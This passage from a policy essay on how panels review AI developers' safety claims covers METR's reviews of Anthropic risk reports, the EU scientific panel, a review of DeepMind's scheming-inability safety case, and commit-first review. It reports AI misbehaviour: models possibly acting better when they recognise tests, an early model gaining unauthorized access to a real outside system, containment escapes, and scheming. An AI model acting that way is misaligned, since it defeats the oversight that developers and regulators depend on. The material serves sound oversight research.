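The sheets also include a note explaining how Chinese law, technical standards and draft rules shape what companies there do and disclose, so that reviewers don't judge them by American habits of voluntary publication. The note suggests that regulatory differences may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments. Other notes cover the EU's code of practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The staff told reviewers that the legal comparisons were background and did not set grading thresholds.

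The note on China might correct a mistake that reviewers who know little about Chinese regulation would tend to share, but it might also introduce a new shared error, since they may all adopt the staff's interpretation. The published findings attribute the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. That could be an effect of the note, or the reviewers could have reached the same view without it, especially as one of them works in Beijing. The staff could have found out only by withholding the note from some of the reviewers.

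### Why outsiders cannot calculate the panel's error correlation

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can measure how often the seven reviewers made the same mistakes. The Institute publishes average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to grade frankly. If three reviewers all give a company's governance a C, the average is 2.0, the same as if they disagree widely and give it an A, a C and an F.

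The Institute's description of its method does not give the number of graders in each domain, which outsiders would need to calculate the effective number of reviewers.

Publishing the individual grades would let an analyst measure agreement but not shared error, because nobody has an answer key for existential safety.

Because reviewers choose their own weights, even their disagreements are hard to interpret. One reviewer might give OpenAI a B for risk assessment because of its external testing, while another might give it a D because it ran no human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Both could have understood the whole sheet the same way and disagreed only about what matters most.

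However, the grading sheets and survey answers are public, so outsiders can check the evidence. Someone who suspects that a particular entry misled the panel will learn more by looking it up than by calculating a correlation.

### What each entry must contain

Compilers can write each entry in a way that lets reviewers notice errors and omissions, but they can't guarantee that the summary is complete. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a general list of what evaluators should disclose. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, has a more detailed checklist.

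In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. For most tests, two of the three analysts separately checked the report against each criterion, then all three settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object. The reports were among the most detailed of their time and predate STREAM, so the comparison doesn't show what developers omit today.

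Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at least partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

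An entry should start with the exact claim under review, stated so that evidence could contradict it. "The model is safe" is too vague to refute. ISED recommends specifying which kind of user a test represents, since a typical user who asks once poses a different problem from a malicious user who rephrases a question hundreds of times. The entry should also state what result would overturn the claim, preferably one that the developer chose before testing. Reed and colleagues found no such concrete conditions in any of the three reports.

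The entry should then give the test conditions: the model version, the active safeguards, the tasks, the scoring method and any departure from the usual form of the test. For example, OpenAI ran a virology test in which its models had to pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used the harder version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but only a reader who knew the test well could have suspected that o3 had improved.

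Reviewers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, including the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and any extra training. None of the three reports gave these details in full.

Sample items help reviewers judge what a test measures. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. When sharing a real question would be dangerous, ISED suggests describing how the testers built and checked the dataset, possibly with synthetic examples.

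Every score needs a sample size and a measure of uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how far the score might vary with a different set of similar questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent. Another model that scores 87 percent may therefore be no better. The interval is wider when there are fewer questions. A similar calculation for 27 correct answers out of 33 gives about 66 to 91 percent.

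The choice of comparison also matters, because a reviewer who sees only that a model has improved on its predecessor will worry less than one who sees that it matches specialists. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model.

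Every entry should list missing results on their own line, with a reason. The reason might be that nobody ran the test, a run is unfinished, the developer withheld the result, or the developer ignored a question about it. If the compilers searched and found nothing, they should record where and when they looked, so that a reviewer who knows of another source can correct them.

Compilers should separate evidence from conclusions and name the source of each. The sentence "the model showed only limited ability, with 12 successes" mixes a result (12 successes) with the developer's judgment ("limited"). If these are on separate pages, a panel can hide the developer's conclusion until reviewers have recorded their own. The source matters because developers and outside laboratories have different conflicts of interest, which ISED wants evaluators to disclose.

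### What the EU's scientific panel can see

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, includes many of these requirements. Companies that sign it commit to sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when they release a model. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how testers drew out the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples.

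These provisions cover the three omissions that Reed and colleagues considered most notable in the 2025 reports: sample questions, full details of how testers drew out abilities, and conditions that would falsify the conclusion. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Smaller companies may provide less detail.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Whether they read the Model Reports is not public. The AI Office is the only recipient named in the code's commitment on Model Reports, and neither the rules for the panel nor the Commission's page about it, updated in November 2026, makes clear whether the AI Office passes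 the reports on.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how panel members can ask for other documents. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead a task, along with two contributors. If the rapporteur needs information from a developer, at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorize the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, for a limited time.

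A formal alert about a risk, by contrast, needs a majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes. If an alert rested on documents obtained in this way, at least 28 of those votes would have to come from members who had not read them, unless the AI Office had given them access by another route. Those members would presumably depend on what the rapporteur and contributors could tell them without breaching confidentiality, so these three people would in effect be writing the shared summary for the rest of the panel.

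The panel has had little chance to test these arrangements so far. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, by late November 2026 members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, but were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations and specific risks.

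Individual members may see more if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model on its behalf. The rules for these evaluations have been in force since August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes them, including how the Commission chooses independent experts and the technical means by which developers must give access to a model. An expert with that access could test a developer's claims directly, but would be acting as an appointed evaluator rather than as one of 60 panel members.

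### One entry before and after

The hypothetical network test described earlier, in which the run with 45 successes finished too late for the document, can serve as an example. A typical summary entry might read:

> The model poses a low risk of autonomous cyberattack. In extensive internal testing, it rarely managed to break into a company network.

With the same information, available on the same day, the compilers could have written this instead:

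| Part of the entry | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Claim | With freely available hacking software, the model breaks into a typical company network in no more than 10 of 100 attempts. The developer chose this limit before testing. |
| Test conditions | 100 attempts on one simulated network, using the release version with its safeguards off. A program scored the attempts, and staff checked 20 by hand. |
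| Effort to draw out ability | One hour per attempt, the same prompt each time, no hacking software and no extra training. |
| Result | 4 successes. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 10 percent for similar attempts under the same conditions. |
| Missing results | A run with standard hacking software and more time is unfinished; the developer expects results in two weeks. Nobody has tested other networks or measured how human experts perform on this one. |
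| Source | The developer's internal test report. Five randomly chosen attempts are in the annex. |
| Developer's conclusion, on a separate page | The risk is low. |

A reader of the first version can do little except decide whether to trust the words "low," "extensive" and "rarely." In the second, a reviewer can see that the claim is about a model with hacking software, but the model had none in the completed test. The confidence interval would not have revealed this problem, because it covers chance variation under the same conditions, and the 45 successes came from changing the conditions. The rewritten entry could not include the 45 successes either, but any of the three reviewers could now decline to give a verdict until the second run was finished.

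## Deciding what reviewers may see beyond the document

Reviewers can learn from a well-written entry that a test result is missing, but they have to look outside the document to learn what the result was. The developer usually decides how far they may look. Across METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's access ranged from the report alone to eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish also varied.

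### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic's first risk report was a pilot covering sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR and a separate Anthropic team reviewed the report, and both had evidence that it did not include. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. Both teams agreed with the report's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument.

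Bowman and colleagues revised the report several times with the two teams. This led them to rework their account of how sabotage could happen and to change how Anthropic trains its models. The revisions also make the final agreement weaker evidence, because the reviewers were judging a text they had helped shape.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy and other material. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It worried most that the model may have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

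METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received, dated February 11, and one of a March 3 version, and told readers to rely on the first. Other panels should probably do the same, because if a developer fixes its report after seeing the criticism and only the fixed version survives, the criticism will seem unfounded.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No report written before the release could have included this evidence, no matter how honest the developer was.

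Reassurance of this kind depends on how well people look for incidents. In January 2026, an early version of the same model gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found this incident only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

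The incident happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But METR couldn't have considered the incident in March, because Anthropic itself had not noticed it. A request for raw records can evidently be useful before any reviewer reads them, because it makes the developer check them.

### The review of May 2026

METR's May 2026 review is the most useful for deciding whether a document is enough, because METR gave one verdict based on the report's evidence and another based on everything it knew.

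The review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used Opus 4.6.

METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also had a gap, since a model could greatly speed up research, and so create much of the same danger, well before it could do the research without people.

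METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a survey question as a negative answer. Suppose a company asks ten researchers whether a model could replace them, and nine say no while one leaves the question blank. "None of ten said yes" sounds slightly stronger than "none of nine said yes, and one did not answer," and it is more misleading if the tenth researcher would have said yes. A reviewer who receives only the total cannot notice the mistake, but someone with the ten answer sheets would find it quickly.

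METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

METR also knew more about Anthropic than an ordinary reader did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company. It tried to mark where this knowledge influenced its conclusions, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

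A panel as careful as METR that saw only the report would probably have said that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, and might well have rejected the conclusion outright. If METR's final verdict is right, that panel would have been wrong. It might also have been unanimous, since every member would have relied on the same weak survey. Whoever commissioned the panel could easily have mistaken that agreement for strong evidence of danger. Adding members would not have helped, because misleading evidence limits the accuracy of everyone who reads it. A more trusting panel might have accepted the survey and reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

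METR had already seen the other evidence when it estimated what it would have concluded from the report alone. It is hard to set aside what one already knows, so a panel that saw only the report might have been harsher or more lenient. Still, this is about the closest these reviews come to a direct comparison, because the same people judged the same claim with and without outside evidence.

A panel can ask each reviewer whether the report supports its conclusion and, separately, whether the conclusion is true given everything the reviewer knows. For the second question, reviewers should list the outside evidence they used. If they all list "no reported incidents," they share another source of error besides the report, and somebody should check how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents.

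### Two sections of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and automated research in separate sections. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the automated research section in November, on very different terms.

METR's executive summaries for March and May leave open whether Anthropic could have blocked or cut those reviews. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the report's methodology, so the veto does not seem to have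 produced a flattering review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews it allowed and would never learn of a harsh one it stopped. A panel that has to accept a veto can reduce this problem by announcing the review before it starts, so that people will notice if nothing appears.

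The misalignment section also contains a roughly two-page review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. An AI reviewer can catch a contradiction or a missing step as well as a person can, and readers can check such criticisms. Claude's praise is worth much less than its criticism, because the section asks whether Claude models might be secretly misaligned, and a secretly misaligned model would have reason to approve a reassuring assessment. If a well-behaved model and a misaligned one would each approve it nine times in ten, approval doesn't change the odds between them. Claude also has almost no institutional independence, since the company under review trained it. A panel should count Claude's comments as part of the developer's material, not as another vote.

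The November review came out of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ended on October 29 after eleven weeks and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews, examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, and read the private version of the risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

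METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is twice the pace of progress before AI assistance.

The public report had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

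The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A panel with only the public version would probably have reported that the models were below the threshold, and its members would have had little reason to disagree. This comparison seems to be stronger evidence for wider access than any difference between METR's reviews, because the private and public versions made the same claim about the same models.

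In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

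Readers can still see the benchmark analysis, which suggests that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That guess is harder to check because, according to Brinsa, the hidden material includes some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other explanations.

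Not everyone on the METR team agreed that the pace had about doubled. Outsiders who want to know which side was right have to trust people who saw evidence that nobody else may see. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

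Giving reviewers more access can therefore leave the public able to verify less. The October reviewers read one report and lost nothing to redaction, while the November team saw far more but had to withhold most of its best evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

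METR had more access in its November review than in its October review and was more critical, but the comparison doesn't show that access caused the difference. The two reviews covered different sections of the report, and the November team also had much more time. The section on automated research may simply have had more wrong with it. Measuring the effect of access would require giving the same section to two similar groups of reviewers and letting only one of them see the private material.

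### A review from public documents

Reviewers with almost no inside access can still find serious faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The team worked from public documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

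Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. Tests on stand-in tasks indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming. However, if a model can cause severe harm without great stealth, a test showing that it lacks stealth does not rule out that harm.

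The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. It aims for a case so well supported that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

Each team member first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. The team then examined its scope, purpose and logic, built a model of the system it described, and brainstormed ways that system could cause severe harm. They worked out four of these in detail. Two members went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch, and then criticized each other's work. They recorded each reason for doubt next to the step it applied to. The team also checked the cited literature and looked for counterexamples. Finally, it developed its three most promising arguments against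 the safety case.

Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own meaning: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small research group or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

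They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases someone with access to an important system made a change that the ordinary controls failed to stop, and nobody had to hide anything.

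The CrowdStrike example is good, but the Knight Capital loss, though large, was well under the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and neither shows how likely a misaligned model would be to get a harmful change accepted. But the safety case claimed that harm on this scale was impossible without great stealth, and one counterexample is enough to put that in doubt. When the reviewers looked for the "threat modelling and examples" that Google DeepMind cited for a related claim about human employees, they found little more than a short analogy.

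Many of the reviewers' other findings amounted to requests for information. For example, they wanted the company's hazard analysis but could not tell whether it existed. Two of them used confirmation theory, a formal way of weighing how strongly evidence supports a claim, and found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

The project took about four person-months, so a review can be slow even without inside access. Its method suits faults in reasoning, which a careful reader can find in the text. It could not have uncovered a miscounted survey answer or a private estimate of higher risk.

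### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced the widest access in this sequence. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, although the company can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

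Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outside evaluators to see unpublished material. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with access like an employee's can examine that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic hopes this will close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

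A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

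There are also financial ties, though they are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of model use that these companies sell, and Gyges points out that these can be worth millions of dollars. Bot Mutiny reports that, for the November assessment, METR took no payment and used its free tokens mostly for data analysis. Gyges also notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 pilot report with Bowman and colleagues. Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that the RAND money was always likely to end up at METR.

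Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's role more modestly, stating that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

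METR's published reviews don't show whether these ties have made it lenient. It has made criticisms that a compliant reviewer would not. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company, in its public report, said it had not yet reached. But in the pilot, March, May and November reviews, METR also accepted that the risk was low. That could be because the risk really was low, or because METR is a friendly reviewer that criticizes the details and approves the conclusion. A reviewer with the same access and no such ties could help to show which explanation is right. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but that will help only if they examine some of the same questions as METR.

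Ties to the company probably affect reviewers' judgments more than their factual findings. A reviewer who likes the people at Anthropic may interpret an ambiguous result kindly, but that doesn't change how many people answered a survey question. Ideally, embedded evaluators would establish the facts, and people without ties to the company would judge what they mean. Heavy redaction prevents this because it leaves the facts with the embedded evaluators, whose independence is in dispute.

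Confidentiality can limit checking even among colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such secrecy may be necessary to get access at all. But if only one panel member has this access, the others will depend on that member's account.

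Working inside the company can also make evaluators more likely to make the same errors as the company, whatever their motives, because they use its tools and hear its staff explain what the numbers mean. If an internal monitoring system misses a kind of misbehavior, the evaluators may miss it too unless they run their own tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

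### Choosing a level of access

Each increase in access lets reviewers check something new, but usually brings more secrecy and closer contact with the developer.

| Access | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer may still miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the terms are clear, the argument is valid and known cases contradict it | Unpublished evidence, for or against the claim | Barrett and colleagues |
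| The internal report | Whether the public version leaves out something important from the report | Mistakes in summarizing the data, and results the report omits | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| The report and the records behind it | Whether the summaries match the original results | Records that nobody thought to request | METR, May 2026 |
| Interviews and internal data for a fixed period | Whether the report reflects what the company privately believes, and whether other explanations fit the data | Material the company declines to share, and the behavior of models the reviewer cannot try | METR, November 2026 |
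| Access like an employee's | Whether daily practice matches the report, and whether there are problems the report does not mention | Problems that the company's own tools do not detect | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |

A panel needs the highest level of access for only some questions. It can start with the claim that would change its verdict if it were false, and ask for the least access needed to check it. In the hypothetical network test, the reviewers needed the log of one unfinished run, which the developer could have sent them two weeks later. To check a claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of a company's research, reviewers need interviews and internal data, because no single record can settle it. For a claim that no serious incidents have occurred, they need to search the records themselves, or at least test the developer's search on incidents they already know about.

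The panel and the developer should agree on publication rights before the panel sees anything. The developer may have good reasons to redact a dangerous method or a trade secret, but it should not be able to block the panel's verdict. The reviewers should be free to say that the developer removed something, whether their conclusion depends on it, and which requests the developer refused. If the developer will not accept these terms, a review based on public documents may be more useful than a better-informed review that the developer can suppress.

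## Withholding the developer's conclusion until reviewers have judged

Even reviewers who have all the evidence can misread it, and the developer's conclusion can lead them all to misread it in the same way. People tend to stay close to the first figure or verdict they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Commit-first review is meant to prevent this by having reviewers record a judgment before they see the developer's conclusion.

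Anchoring can reduce a panel's accuracy more than a single reader's. If seven reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of reading an alarming result correctly, a majority will read it correctly about 97 percent of the time. If a reassuring conclusion at the top of the page lowers each reviewer's chance by 20 points, to 60 percent, the chance of a correct majority falls by 26 points, to 71 percent.

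### The procedure

Somebody who will not vote, such as a member of the panel's staff, divides the material into two packets and takes the reviewers through four steps:

1. The organizer shows each reviewer the question and the raw evidence, with the test conditions and any missing results, but without the developer's conclusion.
2. Each reviewer, working alone, records a judgment, the reasons for it, a confidence level as a percentage, and what further evidence would change it. The organizer locks this record.
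3. The organizer reveals the developer's conclusion and the argument for it.
4. Each reviewer records a second judgment and names the fact or argument behind any change. Both judgments stay on file.

Reviewers should not discuss the case before the second step, since they can also anchor one another. The organizer has to check the first packet for traces of the developer's conclusion, such as reassuring headings or words like "only" and "limited."

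In the hypothetical network test, one reviewer's record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | With freely available hacking software, does the model break into a typical company network in no more than 10 of 100 attempts? |
| Evidence shown | 4 successes in 100 one-hour attempts without hacking software; five sample attempts; a note that a run with the software is unfinished |
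| First judgment | The evidence does not establish the claim. Probability that it is true: 35 percent. |
| Reasons | The claim is about a model with hacking software, and this model had none. Two of the five sample attempts failed at a step that standard software automates. |
| What would change it | The result of the unfinished run |
| Developer's conclusion, now revealed | The risk is low. Most attempts failed at planning, which software would not fix. |
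| Second judgment | The evidence still does not establish the claim. Probability that it is true: 50 percent. |
| Reason for the change | The point about planning fits the other three sample attempts. I have not seen a count of the reasons for failure in all 100. |

The unfinished run later produced 45 successes, so the first estimate was closer. The change was still reasonable because the developer had offered a relevant argument, and the panel can see from the record that it should next ask for a count of the reasons for failure. Another reviewer might have moved from 35 to 70 percent and written "the developer knows the model best." That reviewer would be deferring to the developer, and a panel that kept only the final figures could not tell this apart from learning something new.

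### AI auditors and false assurances

Some of the most detailed evidence on how reassuring claims affect reviewers comes from AI models that audit computer code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations from four companies in 16,572 audits. They used 916 pairs of functions (short units of a program), each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The auditor had to say whether a function was vulnerable, usually with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, some gave a false assurance that a necessary check was present, and others a false alarm that one was missing.

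True notes barely improved accuracy. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, deepseek-chat. In a follow-up with seven new models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. They raised it for two, apparently because the alarm directed the model to the right line of code, where it found the check.

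The models seem to have examined false alarms and false assurances differently. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in only 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. It could recognize most false assurances but usually didn't check them unless asked. Liu and Gao suggest that models search for something when told it is missing but stop searching when told it is present. Not every model behaved this way, and false claims could do little to mislead those that called nearly every function vulnerable.

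Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. Relabeling the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could have been chance.

Checking each claim in a separate step before the audit held up better. In a final test on 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78 to 84 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, listing the refuted claims as contradicted by the code helped more than silently removing them (13 points versus 6). A panel's staff should probably leave a false assurance in the file, marked as false.

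Liu and Gao also tried a commit-first procedure, in which the model audited the function without notes and then reconsidered its verdict with them. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised detection by about 5 points, compared with 13 points from separate checking on the same functions. Combining the two methods raised it by only 6. When all the notes were true, committing first raised accuracy by 5 points and was the only method that made the notes measurably helpful.

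These commit-first results are preliminary. Liu and Gao got them from one model, on the functions they were using to develop their methods, and did not repeat the procedure in the final test. The relabeling remedy had also looked much better at a similar stage than it did later. In the second prompt, Liu and Gao also told the model that the tool is sometimes wrong and that the model should change its verdict only for a reason it had confirmed, so the order of the material may not explain the whole gain. The procedure also delayed the tool's notes on particular operations, whereas a safety panel would delay the developer's overall verdict.

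Overall verdicts have different effects from specific claims because a verdict contains nothing to check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a piece of code "safe" or "vulnerable." On 435 flawed functions in C and C++, six models followed the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more flaws when the label was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe," and Llama 3.3 detected 41 points more. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 detected about 9 points fewer when the label was "vulnerable."

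The labels made models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from sound code. On the 435 repaired functions, Claude's false alarms rose by 32 points with the "vulnerable" label, slightly more than the rise in its detection of real flaws. A prior verdict can be useful information, and an auditor might reasonably look harder at code that somebody has already flagged, but looking harder at sound code should not produce more false alarms.

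A milder label had less effect. When Shahriar and colleagues wrote that the code had "passed" earlier checks instead of marking it "safe," the average shift from the unlabeled result fell from 11 points to 4 in five of the models. Removing the explicit verdict may therefore help even when an organizer cannot remove every hint of the developer's conclusion. All eight models also found more flaws and raised more false alarms when asked to identify violations of coding guidelines than when asked to verify compliance, so the question in the first packet should be worded to favor neither answer.

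### Evidence from people

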